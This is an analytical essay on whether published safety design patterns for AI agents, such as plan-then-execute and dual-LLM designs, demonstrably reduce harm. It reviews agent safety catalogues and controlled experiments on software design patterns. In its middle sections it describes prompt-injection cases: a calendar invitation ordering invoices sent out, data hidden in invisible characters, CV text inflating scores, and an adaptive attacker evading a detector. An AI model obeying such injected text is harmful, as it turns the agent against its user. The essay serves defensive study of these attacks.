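# Do Catalogued AI Safety Design Patterns Improve Outcomes, and How Could We Tell?

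## What a catalogue of safety patterns claims

A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, with a description of when to use it and what its drawbacks are. A catalogue is a published collection of these patterns. Architects wrote the earliest catalogues, and programmers later made them popular. In the last few years, researchers have begun to publish catalogues for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a mail account or a code runner. Many of the newer entries are safety patterns, whose stated purpose is to prevent or limit harm done by or through an agent.

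### From buildings to AI agents

The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who published *A Pattern Language* with Sara Ishikawa and Murray Silverstein in 1977. Its 253 patterns range from the spacing of towns to open shelves. *Software Patterns* (Coplien, 1996) reproduces one of them, "A Place to Wait", as a model for programmers. The conflict in this pattern is that people waiting for a doctor or an aeroplane cannot tell when their turn will come, so they dare not leave and sit doing nothing. The solution is to combine the waiting with something else, such as coffee or pool tables, that also attracts people who are not waiting.

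Alexander and his co-authors used zero to two asterisks to show how confident they were in each pattern. According to *Book Review*, an online review of the work, two asterisks meant that they believed they had found a property common to every possible solution of the problem, one meant that they had made progress towards such a property, and none meant that they were certain they had not found one. They called all 253 patterns hypotheses, including those with two asterisks. The template that programmers later adopted does not include a confidence grade.

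Programmers were discussing patterns at a workshop by 1987, and about 80 people attended the first conference on the subject in August 1994. Later that year, Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides, whom programmers call the Gang of Four, published *Design Patterns*. The book describes 23 patterns for object-oriented programs, which are made of interacting units called objects. It sold 750 copies at a single conference, more than seven times the publisher's previous best for a technical book. Riehle, Harutyunyan and Barcomb (2021) estimate in *Pattern Discovery and Validation Using Scientific Research Methods* that thousands of patterns have followed.

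Some early design patterns addressed protection. One of the Gang of Four's patterns, the proxy, is a stand-in object that can guard access to the object behind it. Telecommunications engineers wrote patterns for keeping telephone switches running through faults, and by the late 1990s security engineers had patterns such as a single entry point for all users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposed six patterns for protecting AI agents from prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an agent reads and meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. In one of the six, plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted material.

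### The parts of an entry

Templates differ, but most share a core. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe plan-then-execute in running prose, and their material sorts easily under the older headings.

| Part of the entry | What belongs there | Plan-then-execute |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The setting in which the problem arises | An assistant with access to a user's email and calendar, to which outsiders can send messages and invitations |
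| Problem | The difficulty itself | Text from an outsider can pose as an instruction and set off actions the user never requested |
| Forces | Considerations that pull against each other | The assistant has to read outsiders' text and needs powerful tools, yet those tools make a hijacked assistant dangerous; constant requests for confirmation wear the user out |
| Solution | The arrangement that settles the conflict | Draw up the list of tool calls from the user's request alone, then carry it out unchanged |
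| Consequences | Gains, costs and new problems | Outsiders' text cannot add actions but can alter their content; some tasks become hard or impossible |
| Known uses | Existing systems that apply the pattern | An earlier defence in which the model commits to a set of tools and the software switches off the rest |

The term "forces" comes from building, where an arch has to balance gravity against the push of its neighbours. Coplien regards the forces as the focus of a pattern because they explain why the problem is hard. They also let a reader judge whether a new situation poses the same problem. For example, an assistant that never sees outsiders' text doesn't need a fixed plan to guard against it.

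### What a fixed plan prevents, and what it leaves open

Suppose a user tells the assistant to send today's schedule to a boss named John Doe.

1. The model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a plan of two tool calls: read today's calendar, then send an email to John Doe's address, with the body still blank.
2. The software around the model locks the plan. Only those two calls can run.
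3. The calendar call returns the day's entries. One is an invitation from a stranger, and its description contains an order to forward the user's invoices to an outside address.
4. The model writes the body of the email from the calendar text, and the software sends it to the address in the plan.

An ordinary agent chooses its next action after every tool result, so the stranger's order could influence that choice. Here the actions are already fixed when the order arrives. Even if the model accepts the order as a real instruction, it has no step in which to fetch an invoice or address a second email. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity, which means that outside data cannot change which operations run or in what order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues value it because it holds even when the model fails to recognise an attack. They consider detectors and special training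 useful, but not a guarantee of safety.

The stranger can still rewrite the body of the email, though, so John Doe might receive a false schedule or a request to approve something he should not. An attacker can do more when the plan leaves more details to be filled in. If the user wants to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant has to work out the recipients from the mailbox, so text in the mailbox can influence who gets the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the user replies to an email from the attacker. Hidden instructions in that email could make the assistant look up sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

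A plan can also be unsafe even if it uses only a few innocuous tools. A file assistant allowed only to find and move files can find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive. The pattern also has no effect on instructions in the user's own request, including text the user has unknowingly pasted from a malicious website.

Agents built this way are less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for email and calendar work, where the choice of actions rarely depends on what the messages contain. A database agent loses more, because without seeing the results of a query it cannot check whether they answer the question or whether it should try another query.

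### Anti-patterns, and what known uses establish

Catalogues can also record bad designs. An anti-pattern is a named, recurring design choice that is said to cause harm. The programmer Andrew Koenig coined the word in 1995 for something that looks like a solution but isn't one. A standard example in software is the "God object", a single unit that controls an entire program. For agents, a plausible candidate is asking for confirmation before every command. This seems prudent, but most users cannot interpret the commands a file assistant would show them, and an attacker can probably disguise a harmful one. Coplien thought anti-patterns might help to diagnose a troubled system, but noted that they leave the forces unresolved. He also considered them dangerous for teaching, because he thought students learn better from memorable positive examples than from negative ones.

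Designs traditionally qualify for a pattern catalogue by having known uses. In *Design Patterns*, a 1993 conference paper that preceded the book of the same name, Gamma, Helm and colleagues tried to give each entry at least two examples from different domains. Other authors follow a "rule of three" and look for three significantly different instances. The 1993 paper draws the strong conclusion that every pattern in its catalogue "works", on the grounds that most had at least two uses and had either turned up independently or served in several kinds of application.

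Known uses show that people can build the design and that more than one team thought it worth building, which rules out ideas that exist only on paper. They do not show how the same systems would have fared without the pattern. Riehle and colleagues observe that "convenience sampling" would be a euphemism for the rule of three, because authors take whatever examples they have at hand. An author who looks for successes may never come across projects where the same design failed.

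By convention, an anti-pattern also needs at least three occurrences, so meeting that threshold doesn't show whether a design helps or harms. In security, repeated use is even weaker evidence that a design works. An email assistant that has run for a year without a successful attack may be well designed, or nobody may have attacked it.

Riehle and colleagues therefore treat a proposed pattern as a hypothesis, a prediction that tests can bear out or refute.

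### Three claims in one

"The pattern works" is too vague to be that hypothesis, because it can mean any of three things. The *system claim* is that a system with the pattern does better than the same system without it. The *catalogue claim* is that people who have the catalogue build better systems than people who don't. The *adoption claim* is that wide use of the pattern reduces harm in the world at large.

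Gamma and colleagues move between these claims without separating them. They write that patterns make designs more flexible and also "help a novice perform more like an expert". They base both claims on their own experience with projects such as a trading tool, where they noticed that patterns made a library of code easier to learn. In InfoQ's *Design Patterns*, the software engineering researcher David Budgen separates two questions. The "design product question" is whether patterns yield designs that are easier to understand and maintain, and the "design process question" is whether they are an effective way of exchanging design knowledge. These are close to the system claim and the catalogue claim. In his view, pattern enthusiasts had given little thought to either question.

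The system claim can be true even if the catalogue claim is false. Suppose that in a fair test, an email assistant with a fixed plan obeys far fewer of an attacker's orders than the same assistant without one. The system claim is then true. Now suppose fifty teams use the catalogue. Some are building research assistants, for which each step depends on the last. They find that a fixed plan breaks their product, so they let the model revise the plan after every result. This removes the pattern's protection, but they still call it by the same name. Others apply the pattern correctly, decide that prompt injection is solved, and drop the limits they would otherwise have put on which files the assistant can open. If the fifty systems end up no safer than those of teams that never saw the catalogue, the catalogue claim is false.

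In *The Origins of Pattern Theory*, a speech to a programming conference, Alexander (1996) recalled his disappointment with the many buildings he had seen made with his patterns by the late 1970s. The daylight or the entrance might be better, but as wholes the buildings were "okay, but not profound", and he concluded that writing more patterns would not help. This was his own judgement, made without a comparison group. He had, however, regularly tested draft collections by giving them to people and looking at the designs they produced, and he reported that many collections of good ideas failed to produce a coherent design. He had not heard of anyone testing software patterns this way, and he asked his audience whether anyone had.

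The catalogue claim can also be true when the system claim is false. For example, a catalogue might help by making a team think about hostile text, even if the pattern the team picks has no effect.

As for adoption, suppose teams with the catalogue cut harmful actions from 4 to 2 per 1,000 tasks. This reassures their customers, who let the assistants handle payments and personnel files, and use grows from one million to three million tasks a month. Harmful actions rise from 4,000 to 6,000 a month, and some of them now do more damage. If the reassurance caused the extra use, the adoption claim fails. If use would have tripled anyway, the catalogue halved the harm.

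### The vocabulary of testing

All three claims are comparisons, and the standard way to make a comparison trustworthy is a controlled experiment, in which the researcher assigns who or what gets the pattern, preferably at random. *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions*, published by Prechelt, Unger and colleagues in 2001, is an early example from software. The researchers had 29 professional software engineers work out changes to four small programs. Each program came in two versions that did the same job, one with design patterns and one with simpler code, and the researchers balanced the groups for experience before assigning the versions. Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can run identical tasks through two copies of the same assistant, one with the pattern and one without.

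The simpler code in that experiment was the comparator, the design against which researchers test a pattern. Ideally, the comparator is what developers would build without the pattern. The choice of comparator can determine the result in advance. Plan-then-execute will look very good compared with an assistant that has unrestricted access to the command line, but perhaps less so compared with an ordinary agent that has few tools and narrow permissions.

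An outcome measure is the quantity used to judge whether things got better. Prechelt and colleagues recorded how many minutes each change took and whether the solution was correct. For an email assistant, the measure might be harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, reported with the number of tasks completed, because an assistant could avoid all harm by refusing every task. Riehle and colleagues sketch a test of a single pattern that varies the problem and observes the solution. This test doesn't measure how harm differs with and without the pattern, which is what a builder most needs to know.

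Without random assignment, a pattern can appear to have an effect because of a confounder, a factor that influences both the use of the pattern and the outcome. For example, companies with security staff may be more likely to adopt plan-then-execute, and also more likely to restrict permissions and fix faults quickly. They would then have fewer incidents than other companies even if the pattern did nothing. In studies of stored code, file size can be a confounder, since a long file has more room for both patterns and bugs.

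A moderator, by contrast, changes the size or direction of a real effect. Prechelt and colleagues ran their experiment once before and once after a course on patterns, because they expected the engineers' knowledge to matter. For plan-then-execute, the most likely moderator is the kind of task. A fixed plan may do no harm when the task is to send a schedule, but it may ruin a task that requires the agent to follow up on what it finds. The average effect across both tasks could be near zero.

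## What support AI agent catalogues give for their entries

Builders of AI agents can consult a growing number of safeguard collections. Four catalogues of patterns and three broader lists of mitigations show the range. A mitigation is any action meant to reduce a risk, so those lists include measures as different as output filters and whistleblower protection. The seven collections differ greatly in how well they support the claim that an entry works. In all of them, comparisons of the same agent with and without the safeguard are hard to find.

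### How the entries got in

Two of the catalogues come from Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), Lu, Zhu and colleagues searched five academic databases and the first ten pages of Google results. They kept 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other organisations. An item qualified if it presented a solution or a tool for responsible AI, regardless of whether the solution had worked. They then looked for reusable solutions in these items. A few papers protected privacy with federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, so "Federated learner" became a pattern.

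*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) counts 63 patterns in this catalogue, of which 22 are for the AI product and the rest are for governance and the development process. It describes the method as generalising from "successful case studies". Generalising from successful cases has the same selection problem as relying on known uses.

The second CSIRO collection, *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) by Liu, Lo and colleagues, has 18 architectural patterns for agents. The researchers started from a systematic review of 57 studies and then searched websites and product documentation for known uses. Only some of the patterns are for safety. Others have different purposes, such as one-shot model querying, which saves money by calling the model once per plan.

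Beurer-Kellner and colleagues started from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Their six patterns are ways to meet this requirement. Some build on earlier proposals, such as programmer Simon Willison's idea of splitting the work between two models.

The newest catalogue is a short one in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a paper about detecting prompt injection. Munirathinam noticed what looked like the same check built in four papers published between April and July 2026. It inspects whatever a tool returns before the model reads it. The four papers had no common name for the check, so Munirathinam calls it the Tool-Result Boundary Gate and claims "naming, not invention". The paper adds two more patterns, each with only one known use in this field, in Munirathinam's own software.

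OWASP, a community organisation for software security, published its list for agents in December 2025. Its ten entries are risks, with mitigations attached. OWASP (2025) reports input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who lead the project, write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that a review board then commented on the drafts, with members from the US standards institute NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute.

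MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems with a list of mitigations. The list grew from 26 mitigations in version 5.0.0 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 32 in version 5.1.0 in November 2025 (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). Cunningham (2026) reports further additions since.

The largest list belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including a California bill and guidance from NIST. They defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and included only items that met this definition. They recorded only an identifier, a name and a description for each item, so an action probably qualified if a source had proposed it as a way to reduce risk, even though the definition,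 taken literally, requires proof that the action works.

### What an entry contains and what it leaves out

| Collection | Source of entries | Contents of an entry | Comparator or measured outcome | Costs and failures | Withdrawal of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI patterns, Lu and colleagues | Review of 274 academic and other items | Context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns, known uses | Template has no place for either | Drawbacks in words | No procedure described |
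| Agent patterns, Liu and colleagues | Review of 57 studies, plus a search for products | Much the same, plus a summary and forces | Names alternative patterns without measuring the difference | Drawbacks in words | No procedure described |
| Prompt-injection patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | A design principle and earlier proposals | Description and example; ten case studies add notes on usefulness and security | Compares designs on paper, without measurements | Both in words, including attacks that remain possible | No procedure described |
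| Three patterns, Munirathinam | The author's software and other papers from 2026 | Problem, context, forces, solution, known uses, related patterns, note on novelty | Quotes one result from another paper, without its baseline | Costs appear among the forces; the paper reports detector failures separately | Author revises the paper; no rule for patterns |
| Agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Community drafting and expert review | A risk with mitigations, often tied to an incident | None in the launch announcement | Incidents in which agents failed | No rule in the launch announcement |
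| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, partners and user submissions | Identifier, description, links to attack techniques | None in the record format that CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action* reproduces | None in the same format | Numbered releases; its parent catalogue has terms for retired entries |
| MIT mitigation database, Saeri and colleagues | 13 existing frameworks | Identifier, name, description | Neither | Neither | Living database; no rule described |

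The CSIRO catalogues discuss costs, but only in general terms. Liu and colleagues warn that guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs, need expensive training data and extra computing power, but they give no delay in milliseconds or price per task. They write that most of the benefits and drawbacks in the catalogue "still require quantification".

They also come close to naming comparators. The entry for one-shot querying lists incremental querying, which calls the model at every step of the plan, as its alternative. According to the catalogue, calling once is cheaper, but calling repeatedly makes the reasoning more reliable. A team could run the same tasks both ways and measure how much the extra calls improve reliability. The catalogue provides the two designs and a diagram for choosing between them, but it gives no results.

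ATLAS grades the evidence for attacks but not for mitigations. Since version 5.0.0, each attack technique has had one of three maturity levels: feasible, demonstrated or realized. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. In CIRCL's copy of ATLAS, the links between the mitigation "Limit Public Release of Information" and the techniques it is meant to counter are tagged "almost-certain". The tag probably describes the link between two records, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about how well the mitigation works.

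The MIT team is more explicit about the limits of its list. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how mitigations interact. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also instructs AI assistants that use its data to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the initiative's earlier report on the same work, has a more basic gap. Many of the 831 mitigations do not specify which risk they address, so a tester has no outcome to measure until someone names the risk.

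None of the seven describes a rule for removing an entry because it failed a test. The nearest precedent is ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems and the model for ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) distinguishes revoked entries, which another entry replaces, from deprecated ones, which nothing replaces. These terms help keep a catalogue tidy, but they are not criteria for what evidence should lead to removal.

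In *Patterns for a New Generation*, Corneli, Danoff and colleagues (2026) set a stricter entry rule for patterns that guide coding agents. A candidate becomes a pattern only after repeated use and review, during which people record its failures and revise it. The template for entries has an optional evidence field. Their software uses the template to calculate a confidence score, giving 0.9 to an entry with evidence and no next steps, and 0.2 to one with neither. But the score depends on whether the evidence field is filled in, so a weak study counts as much as a strong one.

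### Known uses, expert agreement and test results

The support for entries in these collections falls into five kinds: known uses, expert agreement, argument from construction, demonstration and controlled comparison.

The CSIRO catalogues usually support their entries with known uses. Liu and colleagues list three for their guardrails pattern: NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard and Guardrails AI. The entry explains what each product is for, but not how many attacks it catches or how many harmless requests it blocks. Elsewhere, known uses can include measures that are not yet in effect. Lu and colleagues' examples for their regulation pattern include a bill before the US Congress and a White House document still in preparation.

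Entries sometimes list a study only as an example of use, even though its findings bear on the pattern's claimed benefits. For example, Liu and colleagues recommend letting several agents vote on a decision, and they give "collective intelligence" as a benefit, since the group can draw on each member's strengths. The known uses they list include a study in which language models and people voted on 24 urban projects. The models tended to choose alike, while the people's preferences varied. This result counts against the claimed benefit, because voters who think the same way add little to one another.

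Munirathinam cites four independent teams that supposedly all arrived at scanning the output of tools. This looks like stronger support, because nobody can say that the teams copied a fashionable name. Their convergence does suggest that text returned by tools is a serious problem, but it is less clear that they converged on one solution. Elsewhere, the same paper describes two of the four defences without mentioning output scanning. ClawGuard blocks outgoing tool calls that break rules the user has confirmed, and Prismata restricts what a web agent can do with sources it trusts less. If a pattern is described broadly enough, many defences become instances of it, and a test of one then reveals little about the others.

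OWASP's first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, is an example of expert agreement. It covers hidden text that turns an assistant against its user, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which such text made an assistant leak data. Their announcement names an incident for six of the ten risks. The incidents show that the dangers are real. The announcement gives the reviewers' judgement, but no test, of whether the recommended mitigations would have prevented them.

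A demonstration shows that a safeguard worked on chosen cases, but not what would have happened without it. The entry for the Tool-Result Boundary Gate contains one. It reports that Token-Flow Firewall, another of the four systems, cut the success rate of attacks to 12.5% while letting through 97.4% of harmless material. The entry doesn't give the success rate without the firewall. If that rate was 15%, the firewall stopped one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about six in seven if it was 90%.

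No entry clearly rests on a controlled comparison. The closest evidence is Munirathinam's test of a detector of the kind such a gate can use, which ran the same texts through the software with the detector on and off. On one set of texts, turning the detector on raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed attacks against false alarms, from 0.033 to 0.378. The detector added no false alarms among that set's 56 harmless texts, but it added ten on a second set, of 339 harmless texts. In a further test, an attacker who knew how the detector worked cut the number of attacks it caught from 19 out of 20 to none. All of these tests measured whether software flagged a text, not whether an agent with the gate did less harm.

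### The argument from construction

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead support their patterns by arguing that some attacks cannot succeed because of how the system is built. If the argument is sound, it covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The argument for plan-then-execute relies on the agent fixing its actions before it reads outside text. Let *u* be the user's request and *d* the untrusted text that the agent reads later. The model writes the plan *p* from *u* alone, so *p* = *f*(*u*). Step *i* runs a tool *tᵢ*(*p*) on inputs *xᵢ*(*p*, *d*). Changing *d* can change the inputs but not the tools or their order.

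A reader might take this to mean that the agent is safe. That conclusion needs more premises:

1. The model writes the plan from the user's request alone.
2. The software runs the planned calls and no others.
3. Text that arrives later therefore cannot change which tools run, or in what order.
4. The user's request contains nothing from an attacker.
5. No planned call can do serious harm, whatever inputs the later text supplies.
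6. An attacker's text therefore cannot cause serious harm.

The first two premises are about the code, so a reviewer can read the program and check that the planning step never receives a tool result and that the software rejects unplanned calls. If both hold, the statement about tools and their order follows, however persuasive the attacker's text is. It can still fail if the program has a bug or a developer later adds a route around the plan. The statement also needs careful wording when a plan contains a loop. When the assistant notifies the user's regular collaborators, for instance, text in the mailbox can affect how many times the planned email tool runs.

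Inspecting the code cannot establish the premises about the user's request and the harmlessness of the calls, because both depend on facts outside the code. The first premise fails if the request contains a pasted malicious passage, and the second fails if an email is falsified. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim only that this pattern controls which actions are taken and in what order.

Some of their other patterns are meant to make the inputs safer too. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model with no tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The worst a malicious file can then do is be counted as an invoice. The researchers point out that an attacker could achieve the same by replacing the file with a real invoice.

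The code restricts the answer to yes or no, but whether a wrong "yes" matters depends on the setting. The researchers apply the same pattern to job applications, with an isolated model scoring each CV. Hidden text in a CV can raise that candidate's score but cannot make the system mark down everyone who worked for a certain company. This protects other applicants from sabotage, but it helps much less if the employer's main worry is a fraudulent candidate at the top of the list.

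Other premises concern who can write to a source. The researchers assume that medicine leaflets contain no hidden instructions, because the industry is heavily regulated. For a furniture shop's chatbot, they consider the risk from its reference material low as long as that material is internal and excludes product reviews. If the shop later adds reviews to make the chatbot more helpful, strangers can write to a source that the design treats as safe, even though the code that handles the material may not have changed.

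The dual LLM pattern, which developed out of Willison's proposal, uses one model to plan and call tools and a second, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The second model's answer is stored in a variable that the first model can pass along without seeing the contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when a tool runs. An attacker therefore cannot reach the first model or change its plan, but can still manipulate the second. If the second model drafts an email, the draft may contain confidential data or instructions aimed at the user's colleagues, perhaps including a new prompt injection for their assistants.

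In the hardest case, a programming assistant, the researchers suggest that the second model convert outside documentation into a strict technical description, with method names of at most 30 characters, for example. They argue only that an attack would probably not survive the conversion. This may well be right, but it is a prediction about attackers and models that can only be tested by trying to break the design.

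The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on the current class of language models, and they recommend narrower agents that combine several patterns. Munirathinam, whose gate depends on detecting attacks, likewise thinks the strongest protection available is to limit what an agent can do.

An argument that a design protects an agent because of how it is built also doesn't show how much usefulness is lost. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a programming assistant that sees only technical descriptions would lose some usefulness, and their forecast for email assistants is more favourable. Both forecasts are plausible but depend on what people ask their assistants to do, and none of the ten case studies includes a count of the tasks each design would complete.

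## Experiments comparing programs with and without a pattern

Software engineers have been comparing programs with and without patterns since 1997, but agent catalogues lack such comparisons. In the most replicated experiment, 29 engineers changed both kinds of program. The results vary by pattern and, for a single pattern, by group of programmers.

### Four programs, two versions each

A pattern often provides more flexibility than a program needs. Prechelt, Unger and colleagues asked in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance* whether such a pattern helps or hinders people who later change the program. They wrote four C++ programs of 279 to 682 lines, each in two versions, one with patterns and a simpler one with only the functions and flexibility that the program used.

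The 29 engineers met in Munich in November 1997 and wrote their solutions on paper. On the first morning, each changed two programs, one in the pattern version and one in the simpler version. They spent that afternoon and the next morning on a course about patterns, then changed the other two programs. They knew the experiment was about the usefulness of patterns, but not that the programs came in two versions. Everyone took the course, so practice or afternoon tiredness could also explain a difference between the two sessions.

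The first program passes share trades to on-screen displays. Its pattern version used Observer, in which each display subscribes to a data source that notifies all its subscribers. The simpler version had a fixed slot for each display. Before the course, engineers using the Observer version took an average of 46.6 minutes to make the program show a second display, compared with 18.5 minutes for those using the simpler version. After the course they took 20 and 16.2 minutes, although the researchers had expected trained engineers to be faster with Observer.

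The next task was to let the program add displays while running. The Observer pattern already allows this, so engineers with the pattern version only had to recognize that no change was needed. They took 15.3 minutes, compared with 21.4 minutes for those who had to write the feature.

The second program sends data over a channel, with optional logging, compression and encryption. The version with a pattern used Decorator, which wraps a bare channel in layers that each add one function. The simpler version put everything in one unit with switches. Adding error correction took 28.8 minutes with Decorator and 46.2 without. Thirteen of the 15 engineers with the simpler version made mistakes, compared with none of those with Decorator. But Decorator was worse for creating a channel that compresses and encrypts, because engineers had to work out how to nest the layers. This took 6.4 minutes, compared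 with 3 for the simpler version, and six of 14 engineers got it wrong, compared with none using the simpler version. A short question about the channel's error codes gave no clear result.

The third program represented logical formulas. Its pattern version used Visitor, which puts the code for an operation, such as printing, in one unit instead of spreading it across the many units it applies to. The engineers had to add a way to work out whether a formula is true. Before the course, those with Visitor took 47.1 minutes and those without it took 52.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the course, those with Visitor took 42.4 minutes and those without it took 29.5. The researchers suspect that untrained engineers imitated the existing Visitor without trying to understand it. They discarded a second task because most engineers had misunderstood the instructions.

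The fourth program draws shapes on different devices. The pattern tested was Abstract Factory, which creates the matching set of objects for each device. Adding a plotter took 37.5 minutes with the pattern and 32 without, a difference that could also be due to chance. The pattern group answered a comprehension question faster, in 13.6 minutes compared with 17.2, but the difference disappears if one very slow engineer is left out.

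Prechelt and colleagues advise using the pattern when in doubt, because unexpected requirements often turn up. That may be good advice, but their experiment doesn't test that reason, since they deliberately left out the value of future flexibility.

### The choice of comparator

Decorator's large advantage was over the only simpler version that replaced object-oriented design altogether with a single unit full of switches. The two versions of the graphics program differed by only 19 lines, so it is unsurprising that the times were close. A tidier simple version of the channel program might have narrowed Decorator's lead, but the pattern version could also be improved. The researchers note that one convenience function for creating channels would remove its nesting problem without changing the overall design.

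The effect also depends on the task. Decorator helped engineers who had to add a function to the channel and hindered those who had to assemble a channel from existing parts. The claim that Decorator makes programs easier to maintain is therefore incomplete unless it includes the alternative design and the kind of change.

### The same programs on computers

*A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs* (Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues, 2004) repeated the experiment with 44 paid participants, of whom 39 were professionals from 11 companies and five were students. The researchers used the same four programs with minor corrections, and the same teacher gave the same course. This time the participants wrote and tested their changes in a real programming environment, which saved a copy of the code every time they compiled it. The researchers excluded the data of five people,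 one who did the tasks out of order and four who knew too little C++.

The table gives average minutes for the main programming task in each program, with the pattern version first and the simpler version second.

| Task and pattern | Original, before course | Original, after course | Replication, before course | Replication, after course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a second display (Observer) | 46.6 / 18.5 | 20.0 / 16.2 | 22 / 14 | 14 / 26 |
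| Evaluate formulas (Visitor) | 47.1 / 52.2 | 42.4 / 29.5 | 108 / 129 | 99 / 86 |
| Add error correction (Decorator) | 27.5 / 46.5 | 29.8 / 45.9 | 65 / 63 | 33 / 69 |
| Add a plotter (Abstract Factory) | 40.5 / 36.4 | 33.5 / 28.1 | 78 / 91 | 127 / 105 |

To estimate the effects, Vokáč and colleagues used a model that lets a pattern's effect change with training. For each task,

log *μ* = *α* + *βP* + *δ*(1 − *P*)*C* + *γPC*

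Here *μ* is the expected time, *P* is 1 for the pattern version and 0 for the simpler one, and *C* is 1 after the course and 0 before it. The ratio of pattern time to simpler time is *e^β* before the course and *e^(β+γ−δ)* after it. If the course helps equally with both versions, *γ* equals *δ* and the two ratios are the same. The researchers fitted the model only to solutions that were correct or almost correct, because a fast wrong answer is weak evidence about a design.

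Trained participants took an estimated 48% less time when the program used Observer, whereas trained engineers in the original experiment took longer with the pattern. For the 48% estimate, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 73% less time to no difference. Before the course, participants were slower with Observer, mostly because one of them didn't understand the pattern and built an equivalent from scratch.

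Vokáč and colleagues also analysed the original data with their model, and the two experiments still disagreed about Observer, so the choice of statistics does not explain the difference. The cause could be the computers, the payment, the wider mix of companies or chance. The first three all changed at once, and each average in the table is based on roughly six to eleven people. The new data clearly supported four of the 20 predictions about time that Vokáč and colleagues took from the original experiment, and clearly contradicted one.

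Visitor did much worse than in the original experiment. Before the course, only three of the 12 people with the Visitor version used the pattern, although the code contained two examples to copy. The others wrote their additions straight into the units that represent formulas. After the course, four of ten used it, and only one of those four succeeded. Average correctness on a five-point scale rose from 3.9 before the course to 4.6 after it for the simpler version, but fell from 3.5 to 3.0 for the Visitor version.

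Because so many people ignored Visitor, these figures provide little evidence of how well it works when used properly. They show what may happen when a company gives Visitor code to programmers with a day's training, which is probably the more common situation.

### Joint replications and prior knowledge

In 2010 and 2011 several universities repeated the experiment under a common plan so they could combine their data. The plan, set out in Freie Universität Berlin's *Replication of "PatMain"*, replaced the course with a questionnaire about what participants already knew and kept only two of the four programs, the channel program and the graphics program. The organisers considered the stock ticker "relatively uninteresting" and Visitor too difficult. The changes shortened the experiment but removed the two patterns on which the earlier experiments had disagreed most, so the reversed result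 for Observer remains unexplained.

The sites published separate reports under the shared title *Design Patterns in Software Maintenance*. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, lists three of them and classes two as mixed and one as failed. The team at Brigham Young University confirmed some parts of the original, contradicted others, and concluded that the question "remains wide open". In Berlin, Prechelt and Liesenberg (2011) found only one statistically significant result, which confirmed that programmers could extend the simpler graphics program faster than the pattern version. At the University of Alabama, Nanthaamornphong and Carver (2011) ran two experiments on understandability and maintenance with graduate students.

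Juristo and Vegas (2011) ran the "failed" replication in Madrid with eight master's students in four groups. One group produced no usable data because one student lost the internet connection while submitting and the other gave up because they didn't know enough about patterns. Three of the six remaining students have recorded times of under ten seconds for the plotter task, which cannot be right, since professionals took about half an hour. Juristo and Vegas acknowledge these problems and write that their results are inconsistent with the original, but data from six people with faulty timings provide hardly any evidence against it.

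Small, noisy experiments like these are more useful when pooled. In *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment*, Krein, Prechelt and colleagues (2016) combined results from four universities with those of the earlier experiments. Their conclusions cover 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies. The effect of a pattern differed between experiments and between sites, so they looked for factors that could explain the differences, including developers' experience and knowledge of patterns. These factors explained enough of the disagreement to allow conclusions across all the groups. Decorator was better than the simpler solution if developers had at least some prior knowledge of it. Abstract Factory was mostly equivalent to the simpler solution, and developers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it.

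The 2004 replication fits the condition for Decorator well. Before the course, participants added error correction no faster with Decorator than with the simpler version, but afterwards they took about half as long with Decorator. Averaged over the two sessions, the task took about 48 minutes with Decorator and 66 with the simpler version. That 18-minute saving describes neither group, since untrained people saved nothing and trained people saved 36 minutes. A manager who relied on the average would promise a team of beginners a benefit they would not get.

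Opposite effects can cancel out when results are averaged. In the same replication, people adding a plotter were 13 minutes faster with Abstract Factory than without it before the course, and 22 minutes slower after it. The combined averages are about 103 minutes with the pattern and 98 without, which looks like no effect. The groups were small and the times varied widely, so chance may have produced some of the change. Vokáč and colleagues suspect that the course was too short and encouraged people to use a pattern they only partly understood.

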